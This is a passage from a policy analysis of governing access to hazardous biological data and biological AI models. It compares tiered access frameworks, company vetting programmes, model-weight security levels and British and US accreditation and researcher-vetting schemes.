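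| Risk level | Example of a model | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Covers many forms of life but has no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus and is unlikely to work for others | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
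| 4: high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Each stricter requirement for access adds further checks. To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the host calls them or checks their identity, and looks for publications, conference attendance or a relevant employer. It also asks that they complete biosecurity training if a suitable course exists. For a specific project, the host also looks at funding documents or evidence of institutional support, or contacts a colleague who knows about the work.

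Even the strictest of these checks are lighter than those that companies make before selling DNA that resembles a dangerous pathogen's. The companies' checks often include a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The difference makes some sense, because a model produces only information and someone still has to make the organism. It also means the framework relies partly on DNA suppliers to catch what a model's host has missed.

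A developer sets the risk level by considering how someone could misuse the model, using scenarios adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. A model may need a higher level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello recommend involving biosecurity experts but recognise that many developers have no access to them. This leaves developers to grade their own models, and those who want many users have an incentive to choose a low level.

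The framework is also more permissive about exports than the Biosecurity Data Levels, under which a TRE could not release the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Carter and Butchello would let a vetted user with a suitable project have the full model even at level 4. They would rely on a licence that forbids further sharing, although they mention hosting the weights in protected infrastructure as an alternative. The UK Biobank case is a good reason to prefer the alternative, since UK Biobank's contract also forbade sharing.

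### Institutions that vouch for their scientists

Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts should focus on who is using a model, because they cannot reliably tell which outputs are dangerous. Software can compare a generated sequence with known pathogens, but a new design might not resemble any of them. They base their approach on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require a bank to verify its customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

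The scheme has three tiers. In the first, a researcher applies through their institution, which confirms their identity, role and proposed use and checks government sanctions lists. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and gives access to the people they approve. In deciding which institutions to trust, the host might consider whether they have a biosafety committee, do government-funded research or have a good record, and it would set stricter requirements for riskier models. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor them and take responsibility.

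The second tier screens outputs and the third monitors behaviour over time. If a researcher with a declared project on influenza vaccines generated proteins similar to those of a virus, the system would flag them, a reviewer would see that they fit the project, and the work would continue. The same outputs from someone with a declared project on mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation. Repeated flags or odd patterns of use would also trigger a review, and a person would make any decision to suspend access.

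An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause problems could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share lists of excluded users and institutions so that someone banned from one platform could not move to another. Feldman and colleagues believe hosts could introduce all this immediately through their terms of service, with little inconvenience to researchers, because universities already vet staff through hiring, training and ethics review.

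Relying on institutions to vouch for their researchers seems optimistic. A university hires a biologist for scientific ability and its ethics committee approves studies, so neither may have considered whether the person might misuse a model. In the UK Biobank case, institutional contracts did not stop unregistered people from using colleagues' accounts. Feldman and colleagues do recognise that institutions see little of what their researchers do on somebody else's system, so they make the host responsible for monitoring.

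Their treatment of mistakes is less convincing. They let each host set its own review times, appeals process and criteria for trusting an institution, even though a shared exclusion list would spread mistaken bans as well as justified ones. The Pathogen Data Board's deadlines and independent appeals would fit well here.

Feldman and colleagues also accept that their scheme cannot control models that people can download and run themselves. It might not stop a state that sets up a front institution, or a genuine employee who misuses a model slowly and carefully. They expect it to work best against people acting alone.

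### CEPI's plan for a pandemic platform

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use managed access in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe it as an AI platform that would plan and carry out tasks across vaccine development, from tracking pathogens to preparing regulatory submissions. Its users would include researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world.

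CEPI would sort access into tiers, with stricter checks on users as the risk of the data or tools increased. The same tiers would protect human genomes, clinical records and commercial secrets, so a single access decision would cover both privacy and biosecurity. Users who needed the full range of data and tools would also sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. Further protections would include a federated data architecture and an AI agent that monitored the rest of the system for biological risks.

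CEPI's plan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework are similar partly because Sarah Carter helped write both and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supports both pieces of work. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that tiered access is the right approach.

The plan will be hardest to carry out during a new outbreak, when CEPI would need to admit many unfamiliar users quickly. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi stressed that decisions about which users and institutions to trust must take account of local circumstances and be made under representative, transparent governance. CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. These aims may conflict, because criteria flexible enough to fit every country will leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them. Technical development has only just begun, and CEPI is still working out how the platform will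 be governed.

### Access programmes that already operate

Anthropic and OpenAI already ask biological researchers to prove who they are before giving them fuller access to some models. Neither programme is a trusted research environment of the kind proposed for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data. The model stays with the company, but customers get its answers directly and can use them wherever they like.

Anthropic's programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos models began with a small group. In August 2026, *Expanding support for scientists* announced that Anthropic was setting up the programme in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's generally available Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, so most biologists had to use the less capable Opus models. In September, R&D World described the programme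 as open only by invitation to selected US organisations.

Organisations can now apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory entry. Anthropic's own *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the model as available to vetted organisations and directs life scientists to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the vetting determines which safeguards a customer encounters. Under its usage policy, Anthropic applies eligibility criteria specific to each programme.

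Accepted organisations must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. That could be a problem for a hospital or company with confidential records. Anthropic plans an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems.

A biomedical organisation outside the United States should also consider how reliable its access would be. An earlier model, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. A research programme that depended on such a model could stop for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

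OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits its mission. The customer must have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls on insiders, such as regular access reviews, and name someone to oversee use of the programme. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, and a customer that breaks the terms must usually cover resulting claims by third parties.

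These terms apply to OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's line for frontier life sciences research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a further arrangement for selected institutions with service agreements. Under this arrangement, models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse requests associated with weapons.

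Vetting doesn't remove the need for monitoring. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A scientific career can show that someone has a plausible reason to use a biological model, but these users were scientists too. The case is a reason for programmes to compare what users do with what they said they would do, as Feldman and colleagues recommend.

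The UK government's July 2026 guidance is about human genomic data, so British laboratories cannot use it as a security standard for hazardous pathogen data.

### Who would approve whom

All these schemes set out who approves the user, but they are much vaguer about who approves the organisation that holds the data or model.

| Scheme | Who approves users | Outside approval of the host |
|---|---|---|
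| Biosecurity Data Levels | The environment's operator | Platform must be "compliant", but no assessor named |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative framework | Developer or hosting platform | No assessor named |
| Know Your Scientist | Institution vouches; host decides which institutions to trust | None in the voluntary version |
| CEPI's engine | CEPI, under rules still in development | Not yet settled |
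| Anthropic's programme | Anthropic | US government is a partner in the programme |
| OpenAI's programme | OpenAI approves the organisation, which oversees its own users | None described |

In the company programmes, the developer judges how dangerous its model is, chooses the safeguards, vets the customers and watches for misuse. It has the technical knowledge to do this well. But it profits from each customer it accepts, and may lose far more if one of them causes a disaster, so its decisions could be too lenient or too strict. An outside assessor would have less to gain or lose from them.

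The closest precedent for approving an operator is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens. As Feldman and colleagues explain, the laboratory registers with the government, names responsible officials and controls day-to-day access. Federal officials conduct a security risk assessment of each person, and the law bars some people. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could eventually vet researchers who want to use the riskiest AI models, while their institutions would still do the first check. They consider this the most rigorous option but also the most difficult, because it would need its own funding and staff.

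If every host vets its own users, scientists will face repeated checks, as they do at trusted research environments. Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share bans but that each host choose which institutions it trusts. The Pathogen Data Board could give American hosts common rules on data, but they would need a further agreement to recognize each other's users.

### Cost, open science and public data

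Cost is a problem for everyone, but especially for universities. Smaller organisations told Carter and Butchello about hosting charges, legal fees for licences and the staff time needed to check users. Academic groups may build a model on a short grant and then lose the people who could maintain a vetting process. A shared platform would spread these costs but could be expensive, particularly if it hosted many models. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, which would at least give academic developers a practical reason to take part.

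Many scientists also object to restrictions in principle, because openness lets others check, repeat and build on results. Most journals and many funders require authors to share data and tools, and people interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework described having to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. A platform could give peer reviewers access to the full model, but later readers would still have to apply for access.

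Carter and Butchello reply that an open model isn't necessarily accessible, because many scientists lack the computers or skills to run it, and that an API could help them more than the code would. This is true for a biologist who wants a prediction, but an API doesn't help a researcher who wants to look inside the model to find out why it makes mistakes.

Checks on legitimacy could also favour well-known institutions in rich countries. Automated checks could reject staff doing useful work at a new laboratory because it has few publications and an unfamiliar name. Some of the people Carter and Butchello consulted therefore wanted human reviewers and flexible criteria. One said that scientists may be afraid to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. International users might also be reluctant to depend on a platform run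 by the US government.

Data that are already public are the most serious practical limit on the Biosecurity Data Levels. Restrictions on new data cannot remove old datasets from the web or from the computers of people who have downloaded them. Pannu argues, according to Axios, that this makes it more urgent to protect new data before anyone posts them. The effect of protecting new data depends on whether future experiments provide information that existing data cannot. Carter and Butchello consider data a key bottleneck for models of pathogens, and treat new laboratory measurements as a reason to raise a model's risk level. If they are right, controls on new data could still considerably slow the development of the most dangerous models, but if public sequences are enough to build those models, the controls would mainly inconvenience legitimate researchers.

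Controls in one country would also achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same kinds of data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* accepts that, in the long run, all countries with significant biological laboratories would have to adopt similar rules. It predicts that governments will cooperate because none of them benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent for agreement on data. But that project's participants agreed to share data, and it may be harder to persuade governments to restrict data when each can gain a scientific advantage by being more permissive than the others.

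## Whether existing accreditation could certify enclave operators

Suppose a British university runs a TRE for health records. It is an accredited processor for both preparation and provision, holds an ISO 27001 certificate that covers the TRE, and meets every mandatory statement in SATRE. A virology group asks it to host a new BDL-3 dataset of laboratory measurements of how changes in a virus that infects humans affect its spread. The group also wants to train an AI model on the data inside the TRE and let approved scientists elsewhere query the model. Nobody outside may receive the data or the model's weights.

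No published source compares the British schemes with the needs of such an enclave, so the ratings below are inferences. They are based on comparing SATRE's controls, as published in the Scottish National Safe Haven's self-assessment, with the requirements in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* and in recent work on AI security.

| Control area | What assessors already examine | Usable for an enclave? | What an enclave would add |
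|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Risk owners, approved policies, a security steering group | With new content | Biosecurity expertise; classification by biological hazard |
| Staff | Background checks, training, disciplinary rules | With new content | A set depth of vetting |
| Access | Individual accounts, multi-factor authentication, regular reviews | With new content | Hardware login keys |
| Isolation | Separate projects; outbound internet blocked by default | With new content | Compulsory control of the software users install |
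| AI computing | Separation of users on shared specialist machines | With new content | Enough computing power inside the boundary |
| Suppliers | Security terms in contracts, audit rights, reviews | As it stands | Nothing for ordinary suppliers |
| Monitoring | Activity logs; checks that research stays within scope | With new content | Staff who can recognise a hazardous query |
| Incident handling | Assigned roles, incident logs, tested plans | As it stands | Nothing |
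| Audit | Internal and external reviews | With new content | Testers who try to steal the data |
| Model weights | Nothing specific | Missing | Controls matched to named attackers |
| Outputs | Checks for information about people | Missing | Review of what a result could help someone do |
| Outside incident reports | Reports about work under the Digital Economy Act | Missing | A body that takes reports about hazardous biological data |

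"With new content" means that an assessor could keep the existing question but would need a different standard for judging the answer. For example, one of the Act's controls requires "appropriate background checks and/or security vetting" for staff, and checks that are appropriate for tax records may be too light for BDL-3 data.

Outputs count as missing because the existing control protects the confidentiality of "data subjects". A viral dataset has no data subjects, so the university could satisfy the control and still release a dangerous sequence.

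### Security levels for model weights

Theft of the weights would be the worst failure, because a thief could run the model without any of the university's controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Monitoring, output screening and withdrawal of access all become unenforceable once the weights are public, whether a developer releases them openly or a thief posts them online.

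AI security specialists grade protection by the attackers it can probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the five levels:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means mainly states
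- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

The levels come from a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which built on an interim version from 2023. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The five levels remain in use, and newer work has concentrated on the highest, SL5. In March 2026 a cross-industry task force published a preliminary draft of requirements for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues). In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the approach to technical know-how, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

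None of the British operator schemes certifies protection against a named class of attacker up to SL5. Cyber Essentials comes closest to naming one, because it aims to stop common internet attacks. That corresponds very roughly to SL1 and part of SL2, though neither scheme endorses the comparison. The university's TRE may be much more secure than this, but its certificates don't show it.

The BDL proposal also doesn't specify a security level for a model trained on BDL-3 data. SL3 seems the lowest level that would make sense, because it covers criminals and insiders, and a group without its own virology programme probably has the most to gain from a stolen model. A capable state could run many of the experiments itself, which weakens the case for SL5. But it might find theft cheaper, and the stolen weights could then spread further, so a cautious funder might well ask for SL4.

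A university would be far from meeting the SL5 draft, which sets out the top security level. Under the draft, models are kept in "weight enclaves" within a network that has no outside connections, and only tested and signed code can run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth slows a thief who has got past the other defences. Some of the requirements concern buildings and chips, which organisations have to plan years ahead. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

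The bandwidth limit would protect a small biological model less well than the frontier models the draft was written for. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills 2 terabytes and would take about 185 days to copy out over a 1 megabit per second link. A biological model with 7 billion parameters fills 14 gigabytes and would take about 31 hours. The link speed is illustrative, but the ratio between these times is the same at any speed.

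Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model's outputs as assets to protect, because someone could use them to train a copy. This is awkward for a TRE, which exists to release results. An enclave would have to limit the total number of predictions a team takes out, even if each one is harmless.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and describes secure hardware as helpful but incomplete. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, argues that organisations could build SL5 facilities today for models that are already trained, using proven technology such as data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. These facilities would require fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Those constraints could suit scientists who only query a finished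 model, but they would be nearly unworkable during training, when researchers keep changing their code.

### Computing power and staff

SATRE recommends that a TRE offer high-performance computing and AI processors to users who need them, but a TRE with neither can still comply. The Scottish safe haven found no equivalent to this recommendation in ISO 27001 or the Digital Economy Act's controls.

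The university could rent the capacity. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes how CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, provides it for sensitive work. CSCS supplies encrypted infrastructure, while the institution that owns the data holds the keys and runs all the software inside the boundary, so the centre's staff cannot see the work. A university gets AI-scale computing without having to trust its supplier with the data, but is responsible for all the monitoring. An assessor would still have to examine the university's own set-up, whatever certificates the centre held.

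Encrypting stored data doesn't protect it while a processor is working on it. Some AI chips can protect data in use, but Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial ones fall short of SL5, partly because their makers' threat models leave out physical attacks.

The people who run the machines could probably copy the weights more easily than any user. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. Vetting for the top tiers includes interviews with the employee and their referees, and two people must authorise critical operations on a protected model. But the task force does not know whether a private employer can vet people well enough without the government's help.

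A University of Cambridge safety document lists restricted Home Office guidance on personnel security for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. This guidance may be a closer model for British universities. An enclave scheme could require the same measures for system administrators, if the Home Office thought them suitable.

### Outputs and incident reports

The UK Health Security Agency already reviews some biological data for biosecurity risks. Its *Pathogen genomic data sharing* explains that experts on the pathogen assess its genomic data before the agency releases the data to the public or to a TRE. The experts follow a standard method and consider both privacy and biosecurity, and a multidisciplinary group then ratifies their assessment. An enclave could divide the work the same way, but its checkers would have a harder job because a model can produce unfamiliar designs much faster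 than a laboratory can sequence samples.

HDR UK reports that the vast majority of the UK's secure data environments check outputs by hand, so an enclave would probably need software to help. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a tool that screens genetic designs, signs a record of each verdict and adjusts the result to the user's access tier. The tool may miss designs disguised in a new way, and its credential check is only an interface for an accrediting authority, with none connected yet. Somebody would also have to decide how many dangerous designs a screening tool is allowed to miss, and the British schemes set no such threshold.

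If someone stole the dataset, the university could investigate using procedures its assessors have already seen, but it would be less clear whom to tell. The UK Statistics Authority takes reports about work under the Digital Economy Act, and the Information Commissioner's Office takes reports about personal data, but a theft of viral measurements would fall outside both remits. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026, requires grant holders to tell UKRI and any relevant authorities if a project's risk increases significantly. That would alert the funder, but not necessarily other enclaves that the same attacker might try next.

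### The legal limit and ways round it

Even if the university filled every gap, the UK Statistics Authority could not accredit it as an enclave operator, because the Digital Economy Act requires accreditation only for sharing public authorities' data about people or companies. If the university's own virologists produce the data, the Act's sharing power may not apply.

The Authority also accepts only processors subject to UK jurisdiction. A British university qualifies, but an American laboratory or an international vaccine platform run from abroad might not, however good its security.

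Parliament could create a new power that covers companies as well as universities, names an accrediting body and makes it an offence to run an enclave without approval. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report, published in July, set out the government's plans to scope options for legislation, including on the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology, and to review whether its guidance on genomic data should become statutory. But scoping options is a very early stage, and the Starmer government, which published the report, has since left office.

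A contract would be quicker. A dataset's owner could refuse to supply it until an independent assessor had checked the enclave against an agreed list of controls, and could impose the same terms on an enclave abroad. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it. UK Biobank's contracts forbade what happened to its data but did not prevent it, so the terms would need to require technical controls that an assessor can test.

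A funding condition could apply to many laboratories at once without new legislation. UKRI's statement applies wherever the funded work takes place, and covers the use of AI in research on pathogens, the sharing of data on "sequences of concern", and unrestricted access to tools that could enable misuse. Organisations must be able to show that they provide "a secure research environment", and UKRI can attach extra conditions to a grant and follow them up.

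The statement does not tie that phrase to TREs or to any security standard. This suggests that UKRI could require an enclave certificate for BDL-3 work as soon as a credible one existed. The requirement would not apply to a company using its own money, which is the main argument for legislation later.

### How governments oversee pathogen laboratories

The UK and the US already oversee organisations that hold dangerous biological material, but only if the material is physical. In the UK, Part 7 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* requires laboratories to notify the Home Office before keeping or using listed pathogens and toxins, and to have suitable security. According to the UK government's *Notifying your intention to hold pathogens and toxins*, the Home Office passes the details to the National Counter-Terrorism Security Office, which alerts a security adviser. Failure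 to notify can lead to up to five years in prison.

Ministers can change the list by order, according to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes*. The Act also lets the police order a laboratory to improve its security, and lets ministers order it to deny a particular person access.

The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, runs separate schemes. Anyone in Great Britain who possesses certain animal pathogens must have a licence from the Executive, and laboratories must notify it of some work with genetically modified organisms.

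None of this appears to cover the university's dataset. According to University of York guidance, the list under Part 7 covers organisms, toxins and genetic material containing relevant sequences. A file recording a DNA sequence therefore falls outside the law, even when the DNA itself is covered.

The United States has a more centralised system, the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs jointly with the agriculture department's inspection service. In 2024 the programme carried out 196 inspections and had 8,902 active security risk assessments of individuals. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days, according to its own summary.

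A licence would be safer than notification for an enclave, because nobody can recover a dataset after it has spread, so a regulator would want to inspect before the data arrive. The American programme also shows that a government can assess thousands of individuals and inspect regularly, though the staffing this requires would need to be justified for a scheme covering a few enclaves.

The comparison works less well for detecting theft. American laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping problems. A laboratory can often identify such problems by checking its stock against its records. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so an enclave's inventory could show nothing missing even if every file had been stolen. Inspectors would have to rely on logs, network tests and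 decoy records instead.

Britain would also have to choose a regulator. The Home Office deals with pathogen security, the Health and Safety Executive issues licences, UKHSA has experts on pathogens, and the UK Statistics Authority knows how to assess research environments. None of them does all four jobs. In the United States, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) made a more radical proposal in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, which was to create a new independent body for the life sciences.

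### A shared base or a separate scheme

With a shared base, the university would submit its ordinary security evidence once, and a biosecurity supplement would cover the rest. HDR UK counts around 100 secure health data environments in the UK, with no mandatory standard, and wants independent accreditation that builds on existing schemes. Scotland already accredits its safe havens, and the UK Statistics Authority is exploring how future versions of its accreditation could align with SATRE. If that work succeeds, a biosecurity regulator would inherit trained assessors and an established set of questions. Its few specialists could focus on model weights and outputs instead of routine checks, such as whether an operator closes the accounts of staff who leave.

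Security specialists already write standards this way. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, so that organisations that already use it can see what is new. NIST, the US standards institute that maintains the catalogue, is developing its own overlays for AI systems and published a concept paper on them in August 2025. The UK Statistics Authority similarly prefers "bolting on" health requirements for NHS environments.

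The SL5 draft is an overlay, though, and assumes that an organisation will also adopt most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. British TREs start from a lower baseline, which was designed for data that a hostile state would rarely want to steal.

A separate scheme could start from what an attacker might do, and drop rules that suit patient records but not pathogens. SATRE recommends that operators publish their security testing strategy and, where possible, the results. This helps patients trust a TRE, but it could help a thief choose a target. SATRE's guidance on unauthorised exports also accepts that a user might photograph the screen. A photograph of patient records harms the few patients shown, whereas a photograph of one enhanced viral sequence could give away the most dangerous item in the dataset.

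A familiar accreditation could also give false assurance. When a minister told MPs that "accredited" organisations had downloaded UK Biobank's data, many listeners could reasonably have assumed that an outside body had approved them. A virologist who saw "accredited processor" on a university's website could make a similar mistake about her own data, and the university would have little incentive to correct her.

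Separation alone wouldn't make a scheme independent. Under the SL5 draft, an organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities. Self-accreditation may be practical for an AI company, but it is too weak for an enclave that other laboratories have to trust.

On balance, it would be better for a biosecurity regulator to use evidence from existing accreditation but make its own decision. It could accept the existing assessors' findings on suppliers and incident handling, and examine vetting, model weights and outputs itself. It would then issue its own certificate, stating the highest BDL tier the operator may hold, the attackers the system was tested against, and whether users may train models or only query them. The certificate would be suspended if the operator lost its ordinary accreditation, but having that accreditation would not entitle the operator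 to the certificate.

The university in the example could not get such a certificate today for any part of its plan. Analysis that releases only aggregate results would be the easiest part to approve, but a regulator would first have to set a vetting standard and agree to receive incident reports. Training the model would have to wait for protected computing, and letting outside scientists query it would have to wait for a workable way to review what they take away.

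## Whether existing accreditation could certify enclave users

The UK Statistics Authority has accredited thousands of researchers, so an enclave for hazardous biological data would save a lot of work if it could admit them on that basis. Accreditation is evidence that a researcher is competent, has been trained and has promised to keep data confidential.

Biosecurity researchers instead ask who a user is, which institution is responsible for them, why they need this particular tool, and whether they might use it to hurt people.

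| What an enclave needs to know | What British accreditation offers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A check when the person applies | Mostly, though the riskiest data would justify a fresh check |
| Current employer or institution | Not among the criteria | No |
| Competence | A numerate degree or quantitative research experience | Partly: it is evidence of skill with statistics, not with viruses |
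| Training | Confidentiality and safe outputs | Partly: it includes no biosecurity |
| A promise | A signed declaration on confidentiality | With new wording |
| Need for the data or model | Project accreditation | The question does, but each project needs a new decision |
| Criminal record and sanctions | No routine check | No |
| Intent | Nothing | No |

The question about need is the easiest to apply to an enclave. Reviewers of British projects already check that a team isn't asking for more detail than its research requires, and an enclave could keep that rule and have someone who knows virology apply it. The promise is less useful, because the criminal penalties behind it cover only information about people and companies.

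The biosecurity proposals also offer no way to find out what an applicant intends to do, and there may not be one. Carter and Butchello would have a host look at publications, employers and funding, which can show that someone has a plausible reason to use a model. Feldman and colleagues would also exclude people and organisations on US sanctions, terrorism and export-control lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Those exclusions would catch only people a government has already identified.

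### Government clearances for people

The United States vets everyone who wants access to listed pathogens and toxins. Applicants submit a form and fingerprints, and FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases to check whether the applicant is a "restricted person". US law defines that category by specific facts, such as a serious conviction.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and turned down 18 people, or about 0.4 per cent. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and three used illegal drugs. One was under indictment, and one had a legal finding about their mental condition. None of the recorded reasons was a suspected link to terrorism. Four people appealed, and none succeeded.

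A clearance lasts three years and can be used at several laboratories. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 access approvals. The programme is already a working example of many hosts relying on one background check. Its annual report doesn't give a processing time.

British law instead places the duties on the laboratory. Under Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the police can require a laboratory that holds listed pathogens to name everyone with access to them. After naming a newcomer, the laboratory must normally wait 30 days before letting that person in, which gives the police time to make enquiries. Ministers can bar someone from a laboratory, and that person can appeal to a special commission. There appear to be no public figures on how often ministers bar people. Someone who raises no concerns doesn't get a certificate that they could show an enclave.

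The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) vets foreign students and researchers who want to work in the UK on subjects that could help someone develop advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Those who pass receive an Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) certificate. According to FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, applicants give details of their studies, jobs, publications and funding, name two referees and describe the planned research. Officials compare this with academic and official records, and refuse the application if they can't confirm it. Nationals of 38 countries and people with indefinite leave to remain in the UK are exempt.

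FCDO tells applicants to expect a wait of at least 30 working days. Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) records a ministerial answer that officials processed 98 per cent of applications within that time, and that 670 of the 33,945 received between January and mid-November 2025 took longer. In a Commons debate two months later, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the MP Wendy Chamberlain described delays of up to six months and said that some large companies had withdrawn from university projects because they couldn't wait. Both accounts can be true, since 2 per cent of applications is still several hundred people a year.

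ATAS approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and refused 1,343, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The refusal rate was 4.5 per cent overall, 7.3 per cent for researchers and 4.0 per cent for students. The government does not publish decisions by country, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, so outsiders can't check whether some nationalities are refused more often than others.

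ATAS refuses about ten times as large a share of applicants as the American check, but the difference doesn't measure how well each finds dangerous people. British officials consider the planned research as well as the person, while the FBI applies a fixed list of legal bars, often to people a laboratory has already chosen to employ. Neither government reports, or probably knows, how many of the people it refused intended harm.

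An ATAS certificate would also be hard to reuse across enclaves, because it covers only one piece of work. A contracted researcher needs a new one if their institution, job title or project content changes.

### Three applicants

Suppose the university in the earlier example has built its enclave and trained a model on BDL-3 data about how a virus spreads. Three people ask to query the model, and none would receive its weights. The first is a doctoral student in epidemiology at another British university who already has full accredited researcher status. The second founded a four-person British biotechnology firm that is developing a vaccine. The third is a virologist at a university in Kenya who has published on this family of viruses for years.

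| Check | Doctoral student | Company founder | Virologist in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited researcher status | Passes | Passes with enough quantitative experience | Guidance unclear for applicants abroad |
| Project approval on British criteria | Passes if the project is sound | May fail on publishing all results | May pass, but ONS would bar access from Kenya |
| Proof of identity | Passes | Passes | Passes by video call and passport |
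| Affiliation | Passes | Has only his own word for it | Passes if the host accepts her university |
| Links to the scientific community | Passes with her supervisor's help | Depends on his record | Passes easily |
| ATAS | Depends on nationality and subject | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme unless she comes to the UK |

The student comes closest to getting in. If she was accredited to study death registrations, her training taught her to keep identities out of published tables, which is of little use when the danger lies in a protein design. The enclave's operator would want to ask her supervisor to confirm the project and ask her to take a biosecurity course. FCDO will already have looked into her background if she comes from a country that is not exempt and her subject is on the ATAS list. It doesn't do this for British students, so the operator could have less information about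 a British student than about her foreign classmate.

The founder would first have difficulty meeting the criteria for projects. They currently require him to publish all results, which a firm with an unpatented vaccine might not want to do. The 2026 draft would relax this requirement only in exceptional cases.

His affiliation is harder to check, because he owns the email domain, wrote the website and would sign the employer's letter himself. Feldman and colleagues count corporate research divisions as institutions that can vouch for people, but a new firm may have none of the features they suggest hosts look for, such as a biosafety committee. He could ask a university to sponsor him instead, but Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign of risk. That seems unfair here, since a university might refuse because it had never heard of him or because its own scientists were working on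 a rival vaccine. ATAS wouldn't help whatever his nationality, since it applies only to employers that hold a licence to sponsor students.

British accreditation helps the virologist least, although she knows the most about the virus. The UK Statistics Authority's guidance does not specify whether someone based abroad can become an accredited researcher. Even if she could be accredited, neither ONS nor Research Data Scotland would admit her while she was based in Kenya. She does well on the biosecurity checks because she has publications, colleagues and an obvious reason to use the model. But she could be turned away if the host has never dealt with her university and leaves it off its list of trusted institutions.

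A Kenyan researcher could come to the UK as a visiting researcher for up to a year. Kenyan nationals are not exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), so if her subject falls under it, she would need a certificate before starting, even though the model could be queried remotely. If the enclave let her work from Kenya, ATAS would not apply, but export controls might. The UK Government requires licences for some transfers of software and technology abroad, and the enclave would have to find out whether her access or her results needed one.

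### Where a credential would change the answer

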